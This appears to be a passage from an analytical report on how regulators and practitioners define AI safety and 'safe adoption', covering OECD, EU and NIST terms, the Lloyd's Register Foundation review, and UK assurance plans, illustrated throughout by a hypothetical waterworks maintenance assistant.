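| "Safety component", in the EU's Act | A part that performs a safety function, or whose failure or malfunction endangers people or property | A safety function, plus other parts that can cause harm by failing |
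| "AI incident", for the OECD | An event or circumstance in which AI directly or indirectly leads to harm, including violations of human rights | An accident, but with a wider range of harms |
| "AI hazard", for the OECD | An event or circumstance in which AI could plausibly lead to an incident | A hazard and a hazardous event combined |

NIST's list of harms is close to that in ISO/IEC's Guide 51. NIST's "defined conditions" serve much the same purpose as an operational design domain, because they stop a developer from claiming that a system is safe everywhere. But NIST gives no way to decide how much danger is acceptable, so two companies with the same test results could reach opposite conclusions. NIST also separates safety from other desirable qualities. Adelard cites a later NIST report that lists safety, objectivity, security and privacy among nine characteristics of a trustworthy system.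 Under that scheme, a biased hiring program would be untrustworthy without necessarily being unsafe.

The EU's AI Act does not define "safety", but it uses the term "safety component" to help decide which systems are high-risk and must meet stricter requirements. High-risk systems include safety components used in managing a water supply, and the preamble gives the monitoring of water pressure as an example. The waterworks assistant performs no safety function, and it had not malfunctioned when it ordered the removal of the standby pump, because it had reasoned correctly from an out-of-date database. A supplier could therefore argue that the assistant was not a safety component.

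The OECD's "AI hazard" is the most confusing of these terms for an engineer. Engineers call the chlorine stored at the waterworks a hazard from the day it arrives, and they call an event that may result in harm a hazardous event. If the assistant drafts a dangerous order and the supervisor rejects it just in time, engineers would call this a near miss, but it would fit the OECD's definition of an AI hazard. The OECD's usage suits a database of events, where near misses are worth recording. But an engineer who asks a supplier for its "hazards" wants to know what could go wrong, and a list of near misses would not be enough.

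### What the sector rules leave out

There is a good case for regulating AI by sector, without a general definition of safe AI. A regulator that knows the plant or the patient can say which harms matter and who should bear the risk. A single limit would suit few sectors, because a surgeon may reasonably accept a danger to a dying patient that ONR would never accept for a neighbour of a power station. Sector rules also give somebody the authority to refuse a system. Dobbe's objection that nobody can set safety goals without a context largely supports this approach.

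The rules work less well when AI influences safety from outside the equipment they cover. An engineer might ask a chatbot to summarise plant records, or buy an off-the-shelf controller without knowing that a language model wrote some of its code. Adelard expects such products to contain more and more AI-written code. ISO/IEC's usage levels cover AI used as a development tool, but a buyer can apply them only if the supplier discloses that it used AI.

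Human factors are another weak point. The IEC says its draft of the new edition does not consider them in detail, although the supervisor's approval was the main check on the waterworks assistant. Adelard warns that staff may slowly lose skills as they come to depend on AI. No single failure would reveal this, and a regulator who assessed each new tool separately could approve all of them while the operators became less able to run the plant without help.

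The largest gap concerns models used in many sectors. A hospital, an airline and a waterworks might all build tools on the same language model. Each could assess its own use, but none of their regulators would be responsible for the model itself or able to predict the effect of the supplier's next round of training. These regulators also would not cover people who ask the model for advice at home.

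A shared fault would be harder to find because the customers describe incidents in different terms. Suppose an update makes the model more likely to treat missing readings as normal. The hospital might record a delayed diagnosis, the airline a maintenance error and the waterworks a near miss. If each reported only to its own regulator, in that regulator's terms, each regulator could close its case without learning that the three incidents had the same cause.

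## How have practitioners defined safe adoption?

Most organisations that adopt AI buy it, and what they buy depends on a supplier, the developer of the underlying model and the people who prepared its training data. Sector rules cover only part of this chain, so some practitioners want "safe adoption" to cover all of it. Others apply the phrase only to the setting where the AI will be used. A review for the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British charity that supports engineering safety, gives the fullest account of the broader view.

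### The Lloyd's Register Foundation's review

Lloyd's Register Foundation gave £180,000 for a study of AI in "engineered systems" such as factories, vehicles and power grids. According to the Foundation's *Foresight Review on the Safe Adoption of AI*, the study covers the safety of workers, the environment and infrastructure. Rachel Coldicutt, who used to run the technology think tank Doteveryone, leads the study from her research studio, Careful Industries.

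For *The AI Safety Paradox*, Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues (2026) began by reviewing 333 sources on India, the European Union, China, the United States, Kenya and the United Kingdom. They limited the search to 20 days, mostly in November 2025, because the evidence was changing quickly. The sources range from peer-reviewed research to news reports, newsletters and social media posts. The team does not describe rules for choosing sources or grading their reliability, so the review is better evidence that certain harms occur than of how common they are.

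It has five main findings:

- AI supply chains are opaque. Buyers often cannot find out where the training data came from, who labelled it, or what the system costs in energy and water, so they cannot assess the risks properly.
- Existing assurance methods are too technical and miss effects on workers, society and the environment.
- Regulation is fragmented. The European Union, the United States and China have different aims, and none of the frameworks the team examined fully addresses supply chains, workers or environmental justice.
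- The costs and benefits of AI are very unequal, and the people with the least power over the technology bear most of the harm.
- Pressure to release untested technology quickly can displace both governance and assurance.

Vehicle approval illustrates the third finding. The European Union, Japan, China and Singapore have agreed on common approval requirements for automated driving functions, while American manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The fourth finding is harder to establish with this method. The team had decided in advance to look for harm to workers and the environment, including in poorer countries, so it was bound to find some. Showing that these groups bear most of the harm would require measuring the harm to everyone else as well.

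The Foundation expected to launch the final review in June 2026, after interviews and workshops. It doesn't appear to have published the review by early December, and still describes it as forthcoming on the web page for *The AI Safety Paradox*. The team's definition therefore comes from papers it wrote partway through the project.

### A search for a definition

The team says in the literature review that it is examining safety in three areas "rather than redefining the field of safety". Coldicutt gives a different purpose in *An End-to-End View of AI Safety*, writing that her team undertook the review "to arrive at a definition of 'safe adoption'" because there is no shared definition of AI safety. She concludes that safe adoption is "an end-to-end process" that requires safe supply chains, safe deployment and continuing safe operation.

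The two statements are compatible if the team is defining only adoption, not safety. But in her newsletter Coldicutt describes "AI safety" itself in nearly the same words, as technology that is "safely created, safely deployed, and safely used and maintained". That would substantially change the engineering meaning, because safety would also cover the people who make a product, not just those who use it or live near it.

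It would also be incomplete as a definition. Every part uses the word "safely", so a reader learns when a system has to be safe but not how much harm is too much. An engineer could fill the gap by applying the concept of tolerable risk at each stage, but someone would then have to decide how much risk a data labeller should tolerate, and the team doesn't propose a limit.

The team's main evidence that AI safety is a new and disputed idea is misdated. The literature review and a shorter companion paper by Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues (2026), *Levers for the Safe Adoption of AI*, both quote Britain's AI Security Institute as saying in 2023 that its understanding of AI safety was "nascent". The companion paper gives the date as 23 August 2023, before Britain had set up the institute. The institute lists the post under 23 August 2024, and the text refers to work planned for 2024.

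The quotation is also about the danger of losing control of much more capable future models. The AI Security Institute's *Safety cases at AISI* treats capability tests as enough to rule out that danger for the models that existed at the time. The institute was describing a limit on what it could prove about future AI, which is a different problem from disagreement about what "safety" means and a weak reason to doubt a tool that a factory wants to install today.

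Other evidence shows that people do disagree about the meaning. But the mistake could spread, because Rough's House of Commons Library briefing links to the companion paper as its source for the disagreements over AI's risks.

### The safety paradox

Coldicutt and colleagues found that AI measurably improves safety but also brings new harms in every area they studied, a pattern they call the "safety paradox". The harms may appear later, be harder to measure, or affect different people. The review has two detailed case studies, on autonomous vehicles and financial services.

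For autonomous vehicles, the paradox is that better cars may lead to more driving. If people can work or sleep on the way, they lose less time on a long journey, so they travel further. Economists call this a rebound effect. Coldicutt and colleagues cite a study estimating that autonomous electric cars might emit 8% more greenhouse gas over their lifetimes than ordinary electric cars.

More driving also means more chances to crash, but this is unlikely to cancel the gain in road safety. If every car matched Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes, people would have to travel more than five times as far to bring these crashes back to their old number. The paradox therefore depends on counting emissions as a safety matter. An engineer could accept this, because Guide 51 includes damage to the environment in its definition of harm, but she would normally look for damage from the car itself before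 considering how many more people might buy one.

The cars also depend on workers who label thousands of images, drawing boxes around vehicles and pedestrians or labelling every pixel to show where the road ends. Investigators have reported poor working conditions among these labellers in several countries, including Kenya, India and the Philippines, so a pedestrian in San Francisco may be safer because of work that has harmed somebody in Nairobi.

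Banks use AI to detect fraud and decide who gets credit. Britain's financial regulator found several sources of bias in such systems, which could lead to unfair decisions about people from vulnerable groups. Criminals also use generative AI to write deceptive messages and imitate people's voices and faces. The fraud-prevention organisation Cifas says reported cases of financial fraud in the UK rose by 50,000 in 2025, and names easy access to AI as a key cause. Banks respond with more AI, and Coldicutt and colleagues describe the result as circular.

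These two problems call for different decisions. A bank causes the bias by adopting a biased system, and can avoid it by choosing a better one or none at all. But refusing to use AI would not stop fraudsters from using it, and might leave the bank's customers more exposed to fraud. The fraud results from AI being widely available, so it belongs in a government's assessment of the technology more than in one bank's decision about a fraud detector.

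The word "paradox" also makes the pattern sound stranger than it is. Engineers often accept one risk to reduce another, as when a shutdown system protects a plant's neighbours but cuts off their electricity. Many of the team's examples are harder because the people who gain never meet the people who lose, and no single organisation is responsible for both.

### Narrower accounts

Other practitioners start with the setting where the AI will operate. *Assuring the safe deployment of AI-enabled robotics in industrial contexts* (Hawkins and McDermid, 2026) proposes a way for manufacturers to introduce robots that rely on AI, including autonomous factory vehicles and humanoid robots. Hawkins and McDermid, both at the University of York, apply the York group's BIG approach, which combines ethics and safety engineering in a single safety case. They present this work as a foundation for responsible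 adoption, though some firms might see it only as a barrier to innovation.

A safety case for a vehicle that carries parts across a factory floor might argue that the vehicle will stop when a worker steps out from behind a shelf, that staff can tell where it is about to go, and that its cameras will not be used to watch them. These claims cover more than the risk of collision, but they still concern the factory. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, the York group emphasises context and effort in proportion to the risk. The approach could include harm to distant data labellers under its ethical heading, but a manufacturer would not have to start with them. The Lloyd's Register Foundation is a partner in the initiative that released the robotics paper, so the same charity supports both a broad and a narrower account of safe AI.

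The British government has concentrated on who should check AI systems. Its science and technology department, DSIT, wants a market of independent firms that assess AI for the companies that make or use it. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes assurance as a way to measure, evaluate and communicate whether a system is trustworthy. In the foreword, the minister calls for AI that is "working as intended", which is a lower standard than safety, as Khlaaf's example of the lane-changing car showed.

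DSIT estimated that 524 companies were active in Britain's assurance market, which contributed about £1 billion to the economy in 2024 and might contribute £18.8 billion by 2035. It admitted that the quality of their services was unclear. It considered accrediting the firms or certifying their methods, but judged the market too young for either and chose to start by developing a profession with agreed skills. Its plan did not include certifying AI products, so a waterworks that hired one of these firms would get an expert opinion on its assistant but no official certification that the assistant is safe.

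A consortium began this work in June 2026. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) lists the consortium's first-year tasks as a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and a map of the information that assurers need from their clients. BCS, the professional body that chairs the consortium, defines assurance more fully than DSIT does. Its *AI assurance leading the AI profession responsibly* describes assurance as assessing whether a system is "safe, trustworthy and working as intended throughout its lifecycle". This definition separates safety from working as intended and extends the assessment beyond installation.

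The UK government's 2026 *AI adoption plan advanced manufacturing* lists worries about safety and assurance among the reasons that promising AI projects in factories never get beyond a pilot. A tool that did well in a laboratory may fail around working machines and people, and because a failure could hurt someone or stop production, firms want stronger evidence before they use it more widely. Safety matters here partly because it gives firms the confidence to adopt AI. That motive can produce good evidence, since a factory manager has a lot to lose from a bad robot, but it gives her much less reason to investigate harm that occurred before the robot reached the factory.

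### Three verdicts on the maintenance assistant

These accounts suggest three possible definitions of safe adoption. The first requires only that the risk at the site be tolerable when the system enters service. The second requires the system to remain safe there for as long as it is in use. The third, Coldicutt's, also covers the people and places that the supply chain affects.

The waterworks' maintenance assistant shows where they differ. In the table, "the safeguards" are the interlock on the chlorine pumps, the live pump readings and the other measures from the hazard analysis.

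| Situation | Tolerable risk at the site | Safety over the system's life | Safety across the supply chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant relies on an out-of-date database and has no safeguards | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| The safeguards are in place on the first day | Passes, if the remaining risk is tolerable | Passes only with a workable plan for updates, monitoring and training | Unknown, because the managers don't know how others made the model |
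| Two years later, the supplier has replaced the model and nobody has repeated the analysis | Passes on the original assessment, which is now out of date | Fails | Fails |
| The safeguards and the monitoring all work, but people who labelled the training data suffered lasting distress | Passes | Passes | Fails |

The third situation can arise even if the supplier never changes the model. Suppose the assistant drafts 20 orders a day and 1 in 1,000 is dangerous, or about 7 a year. At first the supervisor catches nine out of ten, so he misses fewer than one a year. After two years of mostly good drafts, he reads them less carefully and catches only half. He then misses between three and four dangerous orders a year, about five times as many as before. The interlock will stop some of them, but the original assessment has become much too optimistic.

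Coldicutt and colleagues also cite Anthropic research that supports Adelard's warning about staff losing skills as they come to depend on AI. The managers would therefore have to test the supervisor as well as the assistant, for example by occasionally giving him a draft with a deliberate mistake.

The first two definitions are closer than the table implies. Under the engineering definition, a risk that was tolerable on the first day has to remain tolerable, so good engineers keep checking a system after installation and reassess it when it changes. Coldicutt's warning that few AI systems are "truly finished at deployment" is useful, particularly for models that change every few months, but most safety engineers would agree with it.

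The real disagreement is over the last situation. A labeller's suffering in another country doesn't put anyone at the plant in more danger. The managers could change the third verdict only by choosing another supplier, persuading the current one to treat people better, or doing without the assistant.

### Can a buyer meet the broad definition?

In *Levers for the Safe Adoption of AI*, Coldicutt and colleagues argue that buyers have some power to bring about safe adoption. Buyers can ask about the data and the model, the working conditions of data labellers and hardware workers, the environmental impact, and possible effects on society. If enough customers asked, suppliers would have a commercial reason to find out. As techUK also points out, most organisations buy their AI, so purchasing is one of the most important points for controlling it.

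The waterworks would have trouble getting answers. DSIT found that assurance firms often struggle to get even the technical information they need, such as training data, the model's parameters and records of how a company manages changes, because clients worry about revealing commercial secrets or have never kept proper records. DSIT's list of what assurers need doesn't include labellers' working conditions or the use of energy and water. The consortium could add these when it maps information needs, which would give buyers a standard set of questions to ask.

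Some of the information may not exist in a form that a buyer could check. Coldicutt and colleagues describe Kenyan labellers who find work from Chinese technology companies through informal WhatsApp groups and work without a formal contract for as little as $5.42 a day. The labellers don't know which company they are working for, so a waterworks three or four contracts away is unlikely to be able to trace the work back to them.

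Environmental harm is another difficulty because each customer's share of it is so small. Coldicutt and colleagues cite an estimate that a query to a small text model uses 114 joules of electricity. If each maintenance order takes as much energy as 100 such queries, twenty orders a day would use about 228,000 joules, less than it takes to boil a litre of water. Yet the data centre that runs the model may seriously burden its neighbours. A data centre in Mansfield, Georgia, increased water use by 200 million gallons a year, and people nearby reported contaminated wells and low water pressure. The managers and every other customer could each truthfully say that their own use had almost no effect on those wells.

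The broad definition is also difficult to apply to AI alone. The assistant runs on computers containing minerals from mines that may have polluted somebody's water, but so do the pumps' control systems and any conventional program for scheduling maintenance. If harm anywhere in the supply chain makes a product unsafe, much of the waterworks was unsafe before the managers adopted the assistant. They would need to know how much harm the assistant adds compared with the alternatives, which is easier to answer but still requires figures from suppliers.

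A buyer therefore cannot currently prove that a general-purpose model fully meets the broad definition, and Coldicutt admits that her team is "setting a high bar". The definition is more useful for comparing products than for certifying one. Suppose one supplier offers an assistant built on a large model of unknown origin, and another offers a small model trained on the plant's own maintenance records, which the plant's engineers labelled during working hours. The managers could answer many more of the questions about the small model, and it would probably be easier to test because it does only one job. This comparison is one of the strongest practical arguments for the broad view, since a buyer who looked only at the site might never have asked where the data came from. The companion paper includes small and specialised models among the alternatives the team wants to investigate.

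### Does the broad definition merge safety with justice?

The University of Cape Town's *AI Safety in Africa* (2025) describes an event where one speaker used "safety" broadly enough to include justice, the exploitation of workers, human rights and the environment. Another speaker, Jantina de Vries, asked whether ethics might lose its critical edge when it is treated as part of safety. She worried that people might start to treat political problems as technical ones, or assume that preventing harm is the same as achieving justice.

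Safety and fair pay are separate issues in data labelling. A person who earns $5.42 for a 12-hour day drawing boxes around parked cars may be in no particular danger, but the pay is exploitative. A moderator who earns a good salary for watching violent videos is treated more fairly, though the work may still damage her health. A safety engineer could help the moderator by limiting her hours or blurring the images, but has no special knowledge of what a fair wage is. A company that let its safety team set wages might pay only what was needed to keep injuries down.

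Coldicutt and colleagues argue that nobody can meaningfully assess AI safety without considering who bears the burdens and who gets the benefits. Engineers already accept part of this, since HSE's limit on the risk to any one person prevents an operator from endangering a few people for the benefit of many. But the team's account also covers wages, the right to join a union and unequal access to AI's economic benefits. This resembles the horizontal "concept creep" that Fearnley and Habli describe, and it creates a risk for workers. If a labeller's low pay is one entry in a long safety assessment, a buyer can weigh it against a reduction in accidents somewhere else, which would be harder to do if her pay were treated as a matter of rights.

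Defenders of the broad definition argue, with good reason, that a narrow one makes it easy to shift harm onto people the assessment doesn't count. Suppose the assistant prevents one injury a year at the waterworks, but training it to refuse dangerous requests required people to read thousands of accounts of poisonings, and two of them developed lasting psychological problems. An assessment of the site would record a gain in safety. If the waterworks had employed those two people itself, the assessment would have counted the same harm, and a British regulator could have asked what the managers had done to protect them.

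This reply also partly answers the problem of small shares. If 10,000 customers use the same model, each is responsible for a tiny fraction of the two labellers' distress, but neither labeller suffers any less as a result. Safety engineers at a water plant would not call a job safe because the danger to one worker looked small when divided among everyone who drinks the water. They should therefore recognise that a labeller exposed to violent material has a claim to protection, even if they leave her wages to others.

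The evidence about labellers is growing, though much of it is qualitative. The human rights organisation Equidem interviewed 113 data labellers and content moderators in several countries and documented serious psychological, sexual and economic harm. In April 2026 Coldicutt's team held a workshop in Nairobi with the Global Center on AI Governance and other groups, including the Data Labelers Association. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Darling, I don’t have a dream job. I don’t dream of labour* mentions other research that found African content moderators had more psychological distress than moderators elsewhere. If that comparison is sound, the way companies organise the work in Africa may be making the distress worse, and they could change how they organise it.

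Harm can also move from the maker's country to the customer's. Tech Policy Press' *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* argues that an AI system may be safe where its developers first deploy it but unsafe when they export it. Safety frameworks tend to assume reliable electricity, working courts and a press able to expose failures. If the supplier sold the maintenance assistant to a plant with daily power cuts, live pump readings would often be missing. The assistant would correctly refuse to draft orders to isolate pumps without them, and necessary repairs might fall behind until staff bypassed the check.
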